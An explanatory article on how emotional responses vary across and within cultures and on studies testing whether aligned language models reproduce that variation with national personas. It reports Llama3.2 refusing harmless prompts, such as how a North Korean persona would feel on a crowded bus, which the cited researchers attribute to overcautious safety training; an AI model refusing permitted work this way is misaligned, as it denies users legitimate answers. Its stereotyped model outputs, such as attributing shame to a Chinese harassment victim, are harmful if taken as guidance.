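# Can alignment training capture how emotional responses vary across cultures?

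## How emotions vary between and within cultures, and how models are aligned

People respond to the same event with different emotions. After a quarrel with their parents, some feel mostly anger, others sadness, guilt or shame, and the mix differs between countries and between siblings in one household. Psychologists study how large these differences are, where they come from, and how much of emotional life all people share. Their findings now matter for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because people in many countries talk to these models about their quarrels, and researchers use the models to simulate how people from a given country would react.

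Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Alignment training then shapes how the model responds, mainly using example answers or human preferences. It is an open question whether alignment training can capture the variety in people's emotional responses or yields one typical feeling per nationality.

In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma2, a Google model, what emotion a quarrel with one's parents would evoke. The model answered anger when told to respond as a person from the United States, and sadness when told to respond as a person from Zambia. These answers aren't evidence of what Americans or Zambians feel, and a single word can't show how much Americans differ from one another. Judging the answers requires some knowledge of how people's emotions actually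 vary.

### Feeling, showing, valuing, interpreting

Most scholars now treat emotion as having several facets and look for cultural similarities and differences in each (Tsai, 2013, *The Cultural Shaping of Emotion*). Four of those facets matter here, and they can vary separately.

The most obvious emotional difference between cultures is in what people feel. The review *Cultural regulation of emotion* (De Leersnyder, Boiger and Mesquita, 2013) retells the anthropologist Jean Briggs's account of life with the Utku Inuit, among whom adults rarely expressed anger. Briggs saw some suppression, but for the most part anger seems not to have arisen, because people avoided frustrating one another and were slow to see someone else's behaviour as frustrating. They were still capable of anger, and got angry at their dogs and eventually at Briggs.

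People don't always show what they feel, and cultures have conventions, called display rules, about which emotions one may express and in front of whom. The same review describes an experiment by Ekman and Friesen in which Japanese students watching a disturbing film showed fewer negative emotions than European Americans did when another person was in the room. The difference disappeared when the students watched alone. Cultural differences in expression also depend on the emotion. *Cultural Differences in Emotion Suppression in Belgian and Japanese Couples* cites earlier work in which more individualistic people expressed most emotions more freely but held back sadness more.

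People also differ in which feelings they want to have, which Tsai calls ideal affect. European Americans tend to prefer pleasant states with high arousal (how activated a person feels), such as excitement, while East Asians place more value on calm ones. These preferences also affect everyday choices. De Leersnyder and colleagues cite surveys in which North Americans seek out running and upbeat music, and East Asians seek out sightseeing, picnics and calmer music.

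Finally, people interpret events differently, and their interpretation, which psychologists call "appraisal", largely determines the emotion. Someone who sees the quarrel as parents meddling in an adult's decisions has reason to be angry, while someone who sees it as their own failure towards the family has reason to feel guilty. Children learn these interpretations early. In one observational study, Taiwanese parents of two-and-a-half-year-olds drew their children into talk about shameful episodes roughly three times an hour, and most of this talk was playful. Parents in poor neighbourhoods of Baltimore rarely acknowledged their children's rule-breaking, and when they did, they played it down, in order to toughen the children.

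A model could get one of these facets right and another wrong. For example, it might correctly predict what a Japanese student would feel but not what the student would show in front of a stranger. A prompt for "the main emotion" does not always specify whether the model should give the emotion felt or the emotion shown.

### Engaging and disengaging emotions

Much of the evidence on how typical emotional responses differ between countries distinguishes engaging from disengaging emotions, both of which can be pleasant or unpleasant. Engaging emotions, such as friendly feelings, guilt and shame, connect a person to others. Disengaging emotions, such as pride, or anger and frustration when something blocks one's goals, assert a person's independence. Kitayama, Mesquita and Karasawa (2006), in *Cultural affordances and emotional experience*, predicted that Japanese culture would encourage engaging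 emotions and North American culture disengaging ones.

They tested the prediction in two studies. In one, American and Japanese participants kept a diary for 14 days. Each evening they recalled the most emotional episode of the day and rated how strongly they had felt each of 27 emotions. *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, a textbook chapter, graphs the results on a scale from 1 to 5. For pleasant emotions, Americans averaged about 3 for engaging ones and a little over 3.5 for disengaging ones, while the Japanese averaged about 2.75 for engaging ones and below 2.5 for disengaging ones. For unpleasant emotions, both groups gave disengaging ones higher ratings than engaging ones, but the difference was large for Americans (about 3.5 versus 2.5) and small for the Japanese (just over 2.8 versus about 2.6).

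In the other study, 55 students at Kyoto University completed a questionnaire about a set of social situations. Kitayama, Park and colleagues (2009), in *A Cultural Task Analysis of Implicit Independence*, later gave a shorter version to students in the United States, Britain and Germany and compared them with the Kyoto group. Participants recalled the last time each of ten everyday things had happened to them, such as being stuck in traffic or having a good time with friends, and rated their emotions from 1 to 6. The standard deviation (SD) in the table measures how far individuals typically are from their group's mean.

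| Students in | Disengaging: mean (SD) | Engaging: mean (SD) | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.57 (0.69) | 3.05 (0.66) | +0.53 |
| United Kingdom | 3.35 (0.73) | 3.11 (0.56) | +0.23 |
| Germany | 3.70 (0.76) | 3.54 (0.74) | +0.16 |
| Japan | 2.46 (0.88) | 2.92 (0.62) | −0.47 |

The last column supports the prediction and is the most trustworthy, because subtracting one rating from another cancels a person's habit of using high or low numbers. In the middle columns, the Japanese reported slightly less guilt, shame and friendliness than Americans. De Leersnyder and colleagues describe engaging emotions as more frequent and intense in Japan, but the textbook's account of the diary study reports no difference between the countries on engaging emotions, which fits the table better. The well-supported claim is that, within a person's own emotions, engaging ones are more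 prominent relative to disengaging ones for Japanese students than for American students.

The groups also overlap, even though psychologists chose this comparison because they expected a sharp contrast. If the ratings follow roughly a bell curve, a randomly chosen student from the Kyoto sample would report stronger disengaging emotions than a randomly chosen American about one time in six. For engaging emotions, the chance is close to one in two.

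Kitayama and colleagues also asked which emotions accompany happiness. General good feeling was linked somewhat more closely to pride and similar emotions than to friendly feelings among Americans, but much more closely to friendly feelings among the Japanese. So the same success at work might improve one student's mood more than another's, even when both report it in similar words.

The Japanese pattern does not extend to every country that psychologists class as collectivist (those where ties and duties to the group come before the individual's own aims). *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Salvador and colleagues of 598 Latin Americans and European Americans. As the theory predicts, Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more than disengaging ones, and European Americans did the reverse. But Latin Americans were also more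 expressive overall. Senft, Campos and colleagues (2021) connect Latin American collectivism with *simpatía*, an ideal of keeping relationships pleasant, and contrast it with the moderation of both good and bad feelings that is more common among people of Asian heritage. India fits the theory even less well. *Sino-India difference in collectivism and its association with cultural heritage concerning argumentation* reports scores for how strongly people lean towards engaging emotions. Chinese participants scored 1.38, Americans 0.63 and Indians 0.19, which puts Americans between the other two groups, an order that does not fit a single scale from individualist to collectivist.

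### Variation inside a country

Differences among people of the same country get less attention than differences between countries, though they are at least as important for judging a model. Eid and Diener (2001) studied emotional norms by asking 1,846 people in the United States, Australia, China and Taiwan which of eight emotions they considered desirable and appropriate. They then used a statistical method to group respondents with similar patterns of answers. Some groups appeared across nations, and others were specific to a culture. Norms for pride and guilt differed most between nations. People within each nation also disagreed considerably about what one ought to feel, more so in China and Taiwan than in the United States and Australia, where opinions about pleasant emotions were especially uniform.

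*Adherence to Emotion Norms Is Greater in Individualist Cultures* (Vishkin, Kitayama and colleagues, 2022) analysed 119 samples from 69 countries, with more than 200,000 participants. It took a smaller standard deviation within a country as a sign of stronger norms. By this measure, emotion norms were stronger in individualist cultures, the opposite of what many would expect given the reputation of collectivist societies for conformity. The paper's explanation is that collectivist cultures police behaviour, while individualist cultures attach more importance to inner states and so put more pressure on people to feel the right thing.

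The evidence that emotions vary less among people in more individualist countries is fairly good, though uneven. In Vishkin and colleagues' first study, which covered eight countries and 60 emotions, people in more individualist countries agreed more about which emotions they wanted to have. The result for emotions they actually experienced was not statistically significant, but it was with 48 countries. There, the average correlation between a country's individualism and the spread of its people's experienced emotions was a modest −0.29. A smaller spread could also arise if people in some countries avoid the ends of a rating scale. Vishkin and colleagues checked for this in the first study by running the same analysis on personal values, and found no such pattern.

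If they are right, emotional responses vary more within some countries than within others. A model that gives one answer per country then misrepresents people most in the countries where responses vary most.

Combining a country's average tendencies also produces a profile that few of its citizens fit. Kitayama and colleagues measured several tendencies that distinguish Americans from Japanese on average, including disengaging emotions such as pride, narrowly focused attention and explaining behaviour by character. Within each country, these tendencies were almost unrelated. Of 51 correlations, 27 were positive and 24 negative, with an average of 0.01. An American who reports a lot of pride is no more likely than other Americans to have the rest of the "American" profile. Kitayama and colleagues suggest that people in one culture pursue a shared ideal in different ways, some by standing out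 and others by promoting themselves, and that each way builds different habits.

Nationality also doesn't fix a person's emotional patterns. In studies by De Leersnyder and colleagues, Korean immigrants in the United States and Turkish immigrants in Belgium had emotional patterns closer to those of the host country the longer they had lived there, and closer still if they interacted with locals every day.

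### What people share

Psychologists have long disagreed about how much emotions vary between cultures. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* contrasts basic-emotion theories, which predict universal experiences and expressions, with constructionist theories, which hold that people construct emotions from concepts learned from their culture.

The data partly support both sides. In all four countries of the 2009 comparison, emotion words fell along the same two dimensions, pleasant versus unpleasant and engaging versus disengaging. *Properties of Central and Peripheral Concepts of Emotion in Japanese and Korean* reports a sorting task in which Japanese and Korean participants used those two dimensions plus arousal. Both groups relied most on pleasantness, but they gave different weight to engagement and arousal.

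*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* studied English-language and Japanese participants as they watched videos, using statistical models to predict what they felt from their expressions. A model built on one culture and applied to the other explained only 16% as much variance as a model built within the culture. Adjusting for how intensely each culture expressed emotion raised this figure to 81%, so expressions meant much the same thing in both groups but differed in intensity. Differences in what individuals felt accounted for most of the systematic variation in expression.

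People seem to share much of their understanding of what emotions are like, but differ in which emotions they feel in response to events. This makes language models harder to test, because a model can learn from pooled text that guilt is unpleasant and concerns other people, yet still be wrong about who feels guilty after a quarrel and how many people do.

### How alignment training works

Alignment usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Each example pairs a prompt, such as "I shouted at my father last night and I feel terrible", with a good reply written by a person, and training makes that reply more probable, word by word. Over many examples, the model picks up the replies' tone, length and assumptions about what a person in that position feels. The examples capture disagreement between people only if different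 people answer the same prompt, rather than one writer supplying a single answer.

In preference learning, an annotator reads two replies to the same message and marks the better one, which is much easier than writing a good reply from scratch. If the user is angry with a parent, one reply might say that anger is natural and that they should stand their ground, while the other might suggest an apology. The annotator's choice can depend on what they think children owe their parents. Developers normally keep the choice but not the reason for it, and often keep nothing about the annotator's background. When two annotators disagree because they grew up in different places, the data often contains only their conflicting choices.

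Many developers use the comparisons to build a reward model, a second model that learns to score preferred replies higher than rejected ones. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes high-scoring replies more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A standard reward model gives a reply the same score whoever is asking, so it can prefer one reply for a user in Lusaka and another for a user in Chicago only if the conversation, or some added information, distinguishes the two users.

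Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, using a copy of the model from before this training as the reference point. DPO is simpler to run, but it uses the same comparisons, so it also misses any information about people that they lack. Pooled comparisons can favour the majority's answer, for mathematical reasons explained later.

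### What a model could capture

These procedures rely entirely on language: what people write about their feelings, what they say they would feel, and which reply they prefer. A model has no access to the feelings themselves. Psychologists face a similar problem and address it by comparing methods. In *Emotions Across Cultures and Methods*, Scollon, Diener and colleagues measured the emotions of 416 students from five cultural groups with general questionnaires, repeated reports over a week of daily life, and the students' later recall of that week. Internet text has no such controls. Display rules, memory and the writer's sense of audience all shape a public post about a family quarrel. If people in one country rarely write about anger at their parents, a model cannot learn from their text whether they rarely feel it or rarely admit it.

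A model can therefore "capture" emotional variation only in the sense of matching patterns in what people report or express when asked under particular conditions. This is weaker than knowing what they feel, but researchers can check it, and it leaves at least three possible targets.

A model might reproduce the differences between countries, so that its typical answers for Japan and the United States differ in the same way people's do. It might reproduce the variation within each country by giving each answer as often as the population does, which is called distributional alignment. Or it might respond well to one person, whose feelings may be nothing like the national average.

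Suppose 100 people in each of two countries rate their anger after a quarrel with their parents on a scale from 1 (none) to 6 (very strong).

| Rating of anger | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in country A | 0 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 3.5 |
| People in country B | 25 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 3.5 |

The average answer is the same in A and B, so a model that always answers 3 or 4 would pass a comparison of averages for both countries. But its answers would match those of 80 people out of 100 in A and only 20 in B. Half the people in B are either not angry at all or as angry as the scale allows, and the model would never give either answer. This is an example of flattening, which happens when a model's answers lose differences that exist between people or between groups.

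Distributional alignment would fix that. Over many runs, the model would answer 1 a quarter of the time for country B, 6 another quarter, and so on, which is what a researcher simulating a survey needs. But it would serve individual users poorly. If someone in B has just had a furious row with their mother, a reply drawn at random from the national distribution would assume one time in four that they were not angry at all. A helpful reply would draw on evidence about that person, starting with what they have said, and use the country's figures at most as a first guess when they have said very little.

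## What emotions models assign to people of different nationalities

The one-word answers quoted earlier, anger for an American and sadness for a Zambian, come from a much larger experiment. Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested whether language models attach stereotyped emotions to nationalities, and whether those emotions match what people from those countries report. They found many stereotypes. They also concluded that alignment works at too coarse a level and erases variation within countries. Their data can't support that conclusion, mainly because of how psychologists had conducted the survey that the experiment used.

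### One event, 110 nationalities

The survey is the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions (ISEAR), in which students in many countries described emotional episodes from their lives. Kamruzzaman and colleagues gave four models 7,665 of these descriptions in English, such as "After a big fight with my parents" and "Getting into a crowded bus". The models were Google's Gemma2-9B, Meta's Llama3.2-3B, Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. All four are small and far behind the leading models of late 2026.

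Each model responded to every event as a person from each of 110 countries, 22 from each of the United Nations' five regional groups. One persona prompt told the model to adopt the identity and answer while "staying in strict accordance with the nature of this identity". Two others gave much the same instruction in different words, because small changes in wording can alter a model's answers considerably. The model had to give a one-word answer naming the main emotion it would feel.

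The models assigned more shame to Asia-Pacific personas and more fear, joy and disappointment to African ones. They assigned more embarrassment and regret to Western European personas and more frustration and disgust to Eastern European ones. Some patterns were specific to particular models. For example, Mistral associated pride with Eastern Europe and sorrow with Latin America, while Llama3.2 assigned more frustration to Latin Americans.

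These differences were statistically significant in 380 of 400 comparisons between pairs of regions. But each model gave about half a million answers per region, enough to make even a trivial difference statistically significant. One of the 20 exceptions concerns the best-known stereotype. Gemma2 assigned shame to African personas about as often as to Asia-Pacific ones.

The regional groups are also crude. The Asia-Pacific group combines Japan with Iraq, Tuvalu and Papua New Guinea, and no psychological theory predicts a common emotional pattern for those four. Even for Japan, the student ratings described earlier only partly support the shame pattern, because engaging emotions such as shame were more prominent there only relative to disengaging ones.

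GPT-4o-mini never refused to answer, and Gemma2 and Mistral almost never did, but Llama3.2 refused between 3% and 6% of prompts, depending on the region. It refused 27% of prompts for North Korea and 15% for Saudi Arabia. When asked to answer as a North Korean, it declined to say how it would feel about the crowded bus, or about a father coming home after a long illness. Kamruzzaman and colleagues suspect overcautious safety training, which seems likely, since developers mostly teach models to refuse during alignment training. The sensitivity of certain countries doesn't explain all the refusals, though, because Switzerland and Germany were also among the ten countries with the most, at about 5% each. The researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "sorry" and "I don't", so they may have counted some answers that weren't refusals.

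### Explanations from a textbook

For a sample of 2,000 prompts, the researchers also asked for a short explanation. One event was "Heated discussion with spouse concerning new house". Answering as a Chinese person, Llama3.2 gave shame, with the explanation that the quarrel went against Confucian values of family unity. Answering as an Indian, it gave frustration, and added that heated discussions would be common in India because of family expectations around marriage. Answering as an American, it gave anxiety, with the explanation that the conversation might escalate and damage the relationship.

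The American's explanation is about the marriage, while the other two are about a national culture. The same contrast appears when the researchers sort the explanations into topics by their vocabulary. China, India, Malawi, Russia and Cuba each have some topics about the nationality itself, with words such as "harmony", "elders" and "community" for some of these countries. None of the ten main topics for the United States mentions America or its culture. The models seem to treat an American as a generic person and the others as representatives of a country, although individual answers for Sweden, Norway and Slovenia also cited national values.

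Some of these answers could do harm. In one event, someone reported that an employer had made a pass at them at work. Gemma2 answered "anger" in the role of a Slovenian, "disgust" as a Malawian and "shame" as a Chinese person. Its explanation for shame was that the incident would bring dishonour to the family. A counselling chatbot that assumed this about a Chinese user would suggest that the victim had something to be ashamed of.

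The models' answers also partly follow Geert Hofstede's scales for comparing national cultures, including power distance, which measures how far people accept hierarchy. In a comparison of ten countries, Gemma2 assigned more shame and fear to people from hierarchical countries and more joy and relief to people from egalitarian ones. Llama3.2 showed a similar effect of hierarchy but portrayed people from countries that dislike uncertainty as calmer, whereas Hofstede's account implies they would be more anxious. Ten countries are too few to establish much, but a model that had learned about cultures from textbooks would produce similar patterns.

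The prompt encourages such answers. It gives the model one fact about the person, a nationality, and requires the model to stick to it. A real person in Chengdu who had just argued with their spouse about a house could talk about the house and the spouse. The model also names the emotion before explaining it, so the references to Confucius may be a later justification that had little to do with the choice of shame. The answers show which associations a model has for each country, but they are weaker evidence of how it would respond to a Chinese user who described a quarrel in detail.

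### Comparison with people from 16 countries

To compare the models with people, Kamruzzaman and colleagues restricted the models' answers to the seven emotions in the survey, whose respondents came from 16 countries. For each emotion, "accuracy" is the share of events with that label that the model labeled the same way. A model guessing at random would score 0.14.

| Emotion | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
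|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.85 (Australia) | 0.98 (Zambia) |
| Sadness | 0.75 (China) | 0.95 (Austria) |
| Fear | 0.59 (China) | 0.82 (Austria) |
| Guilt | 0.47 (China) | 0.87 (Australia) |
| Disgust | 0.31 (Zambia) | 0.70 (Spain) |
| Anger | 0.33 (Sweden) | 0.66 (Malawi) |
| Shame | 0.20 (Australia, USA) | 0.65 (Malawi) |

These figures are averages across the four models. Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that models handle joy and sadness reliably but miss subtler negative emotions that depend more on culture.

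Averaged over the seven emotions, Malawi scores highest, at 0.74, while Sweden scores 0.58 and China 0.55. This order is surprising because, if models simply understood Western countries best, the United States and Sweden should do well and Malawi badly.

Single models also strongly affect some figures. Australia's 0.85 for joy, the lowest in the table, is due to Llama3.2, which scored 0.48 while the other three scored at least 0.95. On anger in Norway, Mistral scored 0.76 and the others about 0.35. The models were given the same events, so differences this large between them can't come from Norwegian culture.

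The high scores for sadness are less impressive than they look, because the measure counts how many of the sad events a model recognised but not how often it answered "sadness" to events with other labels. A model that answered "sadness" every time would score a perfect 1.00 for sadness and zero for everything else. The appendix also gives F1 scores, which normally penalise the overuse of a label, but these can be calculated from the accuracy figures alone, so they include no such penalty.

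This also affects how to read the results on guilt and shame. Models recognised guilt in 87% of the Australian events labelled as guilt, but shame in only 20% of those labelled as shame. They may misunderstand Australian shame, or they may tend to label any self-critical feeling "guilt" when the person is Australian, which would raise the guilt score and lower the shame score.

### What adding gender changed

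The survey recorded respondents' gender, so the researchers repeated the test with personas such as "a male" or "a female" from a given country. Models assigned anger and shame more often to men, and sadness and fear more often to women. This largely matches the gender stereotypes that Plaza-Del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues had reported earlier in *Angry Men, Sad Women*.

With information about gender, accuracy rose for stereotyped combinations of gender and emotion, from 0.66 to 0.78 for anger in Malawian men and from 0.95 to 0.99 for sadness in Austrian women. Accuracy on joy and guilt mostly fell. Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that information about gender sharpens predictions where it reinforces a stereotype. But a model that predicts anger more often for all men will correctly label more of the events that made men angry, whether or not it has become better at distinguishing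 anger from other emotions. Accuracy on anger doesn't count the other events it mislabels as anger.

The gender figures are too uniform to rely on for anything beyond the direction of the change. Accuracy on men's anger rises by exactly 0.05 in 15 of the 16 countries, and accuracy on women's fear rises by exactly 0.05 in all 16. Results from separate groups of respondents would normally vary more.

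### What the researchers mean by a fair model

Kamruzzaman and colleagues argue that a fair and aligned model should reflect a culture's emotional norms without stereotyping its members, and should mirror the diversity of responses within each community. They claim that current alignment techniques are too coarse to do this, and that models relate countries to emotions in a way that "collapses meaningful within-country variation".

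The standard is sensible but hard to apply consistently. In the gender test, models assigned joy to men and women about equally often in every region, and the researchers call this result desirable and unbiased. Elsewhere they want models to reproduce real differences between groups, so equal treatment is right only if men and women feel joy equally often. The researchers acknowledge a tension between treating groups alike and adapting to them, and say they aren't trying to settle how finely a model should distinguish between people.

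To test the claim about coarseness, researchers would need to know at least how widely people within a country differ in their response to the same event and what the model was like before alignment. The experiment provides neither piece of information.

### What the survey asked

The difficulty begins with how ISEAR's organisers collected the events. According to the University of Geneva's *Research Material*, a guide to the data the university shares, the survey named seven emotions and asked students to report situations in which they had experienced each one. *Crowdsourcing and Validating* (2019) describes the same procedure.

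Suppose a student in Lusaka had a serious row with her parents in which she shouted, regretted it and cried. She might describe this row whether she was asked for a time when she felt anger or a time when she felt guilt. The label in the data records which emotion she was asked about and leaves out the rest of what she felt. It also doesn't show how other Zambians would have felt in her place, because nobody asked them about her row.

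Accuracy here measures whether a model can tell which of seven questions a student was answering. This is a reasonable test of reading emotion from a description, but it can't show whether a model represents a country's range of responses, because the data contain only one person's label for each event.

ISEAR also can't show whether the regional patterns, such as the extra joy that models gave African personas, are distortions. The survey asked every student for one event per emotion, so each label appears about 1,095 times. These totals don't measure how often people feel each emotion, so they can't show whether Zambians feel joy more often than Swedes.

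People's emotions are also more mixed than a single label suggests. *Emotional Experiences in Everyday Life* (Scherer and Tannenbaum, 1986) reports a telephone survey that asked respondents about their most recent strongly emotional situation, without specifying which emotion. Only happiness and anger were relatively pure. Most of the other feelings were blends, most often of anger with sadness or sadness with fear. A model that answers "sadness" for an event labelled "anger" may therefore have named an emotion the student did feel.

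People also often misidentify emotions from descriptions of events. *Profiles of Emotion-antecedent Appraisal* (Scherer, 1997) describes research by Reisenzein and Hofmann in which judges who read full descriptions of events named the correct emotion 65 to 70% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's averages in the 16 countries ranged from 0.60 to 0.76. The comparison is rough because the judges read about different events and had more information about each one, but it suggests that many of the models' errors come from ambiguous descriptions that people would also misjudge.

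Other events are too easy because they name the emotion, so a model can label them correctly by copying a word from the text. One that Llama3.2 refused includes the words "I felt anger and insult", and the story of the father's return begins "I felt the greatest burst of joy". The share of such events is unknown, but they raise accuracy without testing knowledge of culture, and they may raise it more for some emotions or countries than for others.

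The data also come from only some of the 2,921 students in 37 countries who took the full survey. At seven events each, the 7,665 events represent only about 1,100 students, or roughly 70 per country. A score near 0.5 based on 70 events could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction. The gap between Sweden and Malawi on anger is too large to be due to sampling error, but many smaller gaps between countries could be. Scherer and colleagues designed the survey in 1984, and the students who took it can't represent the whole population of their countries today.

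### Whose culture makes the difference

Low accuracy for Sweden, for example, could mean that the model plays a Swede badly or that the events Swedish students wrote down are hard for anyone to label. Comparing each country's persona with that country's respondents can't separate these explanations. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026) separates them by pairing every event with every nationality. It calls the person who had the experience and described it the "generator", and the persona that the model adopts to judge it the "interpreter". A model playing an Indian can then judge an event that a Swiss student wrote down.

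The study used 350 ISEAR events from each of 15 countries, 50 for each of seven emotions. Versions of GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude, Mistral, Qwen2 and DeepSeek responded to each event as personas from all 15 countries, choosing among the same seven emotions. The tests used one persona prompt in English and settings that minimise random variation.

GPT-4o's accuracy depended much more on the generator's country than on the interpreter's. Average accuracy ranged from 0.62 for events from China to 0.80 for events from Austria and Malawi. The averages for the 15 interpreter personas all fell between 0.72 and 0.75, so telling GPT-4o that it was Malawian, American or Chinese made almost no difference to how often it recovered the label.

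GPT-4o scored no higher on average when its persona came from the same country as the writer (0.74, the same as its overall score), although a matching persona should have an advantage if the model knows how people there feel. The clearest exception is China, where the Chinese persona scored 0.67 on Chinese events against an average of 0.62. Turdubaeva and Lee also cite Austria and Malawi as cases where matching helped, but their table gives little support for this. Five other personas did as well as the Austrian one on Austrian events, and the Indian persona did better than the Malawian one on Malawian events. On events from Brazil, the Brazilian persona had the lowest score of all 15.

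Two personas can be equally accurate and still give different answers, because they can make different mistakes. Turdubaeva and Lee report that models attributed more shame to Chinese personas, but in most cases such shifts didn't bring the answers closer to the students' labels. *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs* (2025) examined a different kind of judgement, how models with national personas rate other countries. The ratings correlated with human surveys but didn't closely match their values.

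It isn't clear why Chinese events are so hard for the models. Chinese students may have described situations that require local knowledge or written shorter descriptions, or their descriptions may have lost more meaning in translation. Both studies gave the models only English text, so neither shows whether prompts in the respondents' own languages would have helped.

The study also confirms the doubt about sadness, as the models often labelled anger, disgust and shame as "sadness". Mistral recognised 95% of the sad events, but only because it applied the label to so many others. The models confused guilt and shame most often, followed by anger and disgust. These confusions occurred whatever the persona's nationality, so much of the difficulty with "subtler" emotions lies in distinguishing similar feelings in a short text. The results for individual models are not very stable, though. Mistral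 hardly recognised anger in this study, whereas a Mistral model had the best scores for anger in the earlier one.

### What the evidence leaves open about alignment

ISEAR contains information about variation that neither study used. Besides describing each event, students rated how intense the emotion was and how much they tried to hide it, and answered questions about how they had interpreted the event. *Evidence for Universality in Phenomenological Emotion Response System Coherence* (Matsumoto, Nezlek and Koopmann, 2007) reanalysed the ratings of feelings and reactions and found that the vast majority of the variation lay within countries. *The Role of Culture in Emotion-Antecedent Appraisal* (Scherer, 1997) found that African respondents tended to see the events behind their emotions as more unfair, more immoral and more the result of outside causes than respondents from other regions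 did. Researchers could ask a model to predict how these ratings are distributed in each country. This would be a better test of whether the model captures variation than asking for a single word, although each student rated a different event.

Poor results alone wouldn't show that alignment training was responsible. Neither Kamruzzaman and colleagues nor Turdubaeva and Lee compared a model before and after alignment. The link between Chinese people and shame may come from pretraining text, since Kamruzzaman and colleagues trace such biases mainly to material from the web. Alignment might then have strengthened the link, weakened it or left it unchanged. It might also have made the model more likely to play a national character when prompted to. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to ask a model the same questions at each stage of its training and record how often it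 gives each answer.

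## How much of the spread in human answers models reproduce

Bhattacharyya and colleagues recorded how often six language models chose each point on a rating scale and compared the results with people's answers to the same questions. The comparison shows how much of the variety in people's answers the models reproduce, but it can't show what alignment training changed, because all six models had already gone through it.

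### What people said they would express

The human answers come from a survey by Salvador and colleagues, *Emotionally expressive interdependence in Latin America* (2024). The 598 participants were 198 European Americans (white, without Hispanic ancestry), 197 Mexicans and 203 Chileans. They imagined four situations: doing well on an exam or assignment, doing poorly on one, hearing that something good had happened to friends or family, and hearing that something bad had happened to them. For each situation they rated 12 emotions from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very strongly). Eight were engaging or disengaging emotions, and the other four were calm, happy, unhappy and elated.

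Survey participants rated how strongly they would express each emotion through gestures or facial expressions while discussing the situation with friends and family. They did not rate how strongly they would feel it, so someone who is proud of an exam result but plays it down at dinner should give pride a low rating.

Kitayama, Salvador and colleagues (2022), in *Varieties of Interdependence and the Emergence of the Modern West*, also report that Latin Americans favoured engaging emotions and European Americans disengaging ones. According to Kitayama and Salvador (2024), in *Cultural Psychology*, this contrast depended on the situation. Latin Americans were most inclined to express friendly feelings when something bad had happened to another person, while European Americans were most inclined to express emotions such as pride when something good had happened to themselves.

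Bhattacharyya and colleagues classify anger as engaging and guilt as disengaging in one table, but do the reverse in their text. The text is right, because Salvador and colleagues call guilt an engaging emotion in their abstract, and Kitayama and Salvador list anger among the disengaging ones. The table is probably a slip, since Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat guilt as engaging when they discuss their results. If the error did enter the calculations, it would distort the results for negative emotions and any totals that include them.

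### Too much warmth for the American persona

The six models were DeepSeek R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Microsoft's Phi 4, Mistral 7B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, and a small OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT 4o-mini in one place and o4-mini in another. None was among the leading models of late 2026.

Each model answered as a white American, a Mexican or a Chilean. The persona prompts repeated the survey's criteria for recruiting participants, and the Mexican and Chilean prompts were in Spanish. The model rated one emotion in one situation per prompt, which made 48 prompts per persona. It answered each prompt 190 times, roughly the number of participants from each country.

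All six models rated engaging emotions higher than disengaging ones for the American persona, the reverse of what the American participants did. They matched the Latin American pattern, but only because they rated engaging emotions higher for everyone.

The error was in the relative size of two gaps, one among pleasant emotions and one among unpleasant ones. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' reanalysis of the human data, American participants rated closeness and friendly feelings above pride and self-esteem. They also rated anger and frustration above guilt and shame, and this second gap must have been larger, since disengaging emotions came out ahead overall. All six models reproduced the first gap, and all except Mistral reproduced the second. But the models made the gap for pleasant emotions larger, so even those that got both directions right misrepresented the group by putting engaging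 emotions ahead overall.

Pride should be most prominent after success in an exam. People in both groups favoured disengaging emotions in this situation, Americans more than Latin Americans. Most models also favoured them, but more strongly for the Latin American personas. Gemini and Qwen had the American persona express mainly closeness and friendliness.

### Counting the answers a model uses

A model could get these averages wrong and still vary as much as people do. To measure the variety itself, Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated the effective number of answers:

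N = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of answers at one point of the scale, and the sum runs over all six points. The sum with its minus sign is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answers are. N ranges from 1, when every answer is the same, to 6, when all six ratings are equally common.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
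| Group with varied answers | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 1.74 | 5.7 |
| Group with similar answers | 0% | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0.64 | 1.9 |

The second group uses three ratings, but its effective number of ratings is below 2 because most of the answers are the same rating. The effective number hardly changes when one or two people give an unusual answer, unlike a count of the ratings used.

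The averages across emotions, and for the models also across all six, were as follows.

| Country | Models | People | Models as a share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.79 | 4.94 | 56% |
| Mexico | 3.30 | 5.26 | 63% |
| Chile | 3.23 | 5.26 | 61% |

The models did worst on the American persona, although their training text contains more about Americans than about Mexicans or Chileans. Qwen was the most extreme case, with an effective number between 1 and 2 for that persona. The models did vary enough in a few places. Phi and Qwen matched or exceeded the human spread for friendly feelings when they answered as Latin Americans.

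The models also reproduced one difference between the countries. Their answers, like people's, varied least for the United States. This fits Vishkin and colleagues' finding that emotions vary less within individualist countries. The match between models and people may be a coincidence, however, because the American prompts were in English and the others in Spanish, and the language alone could have changed how much the models' answers varied.

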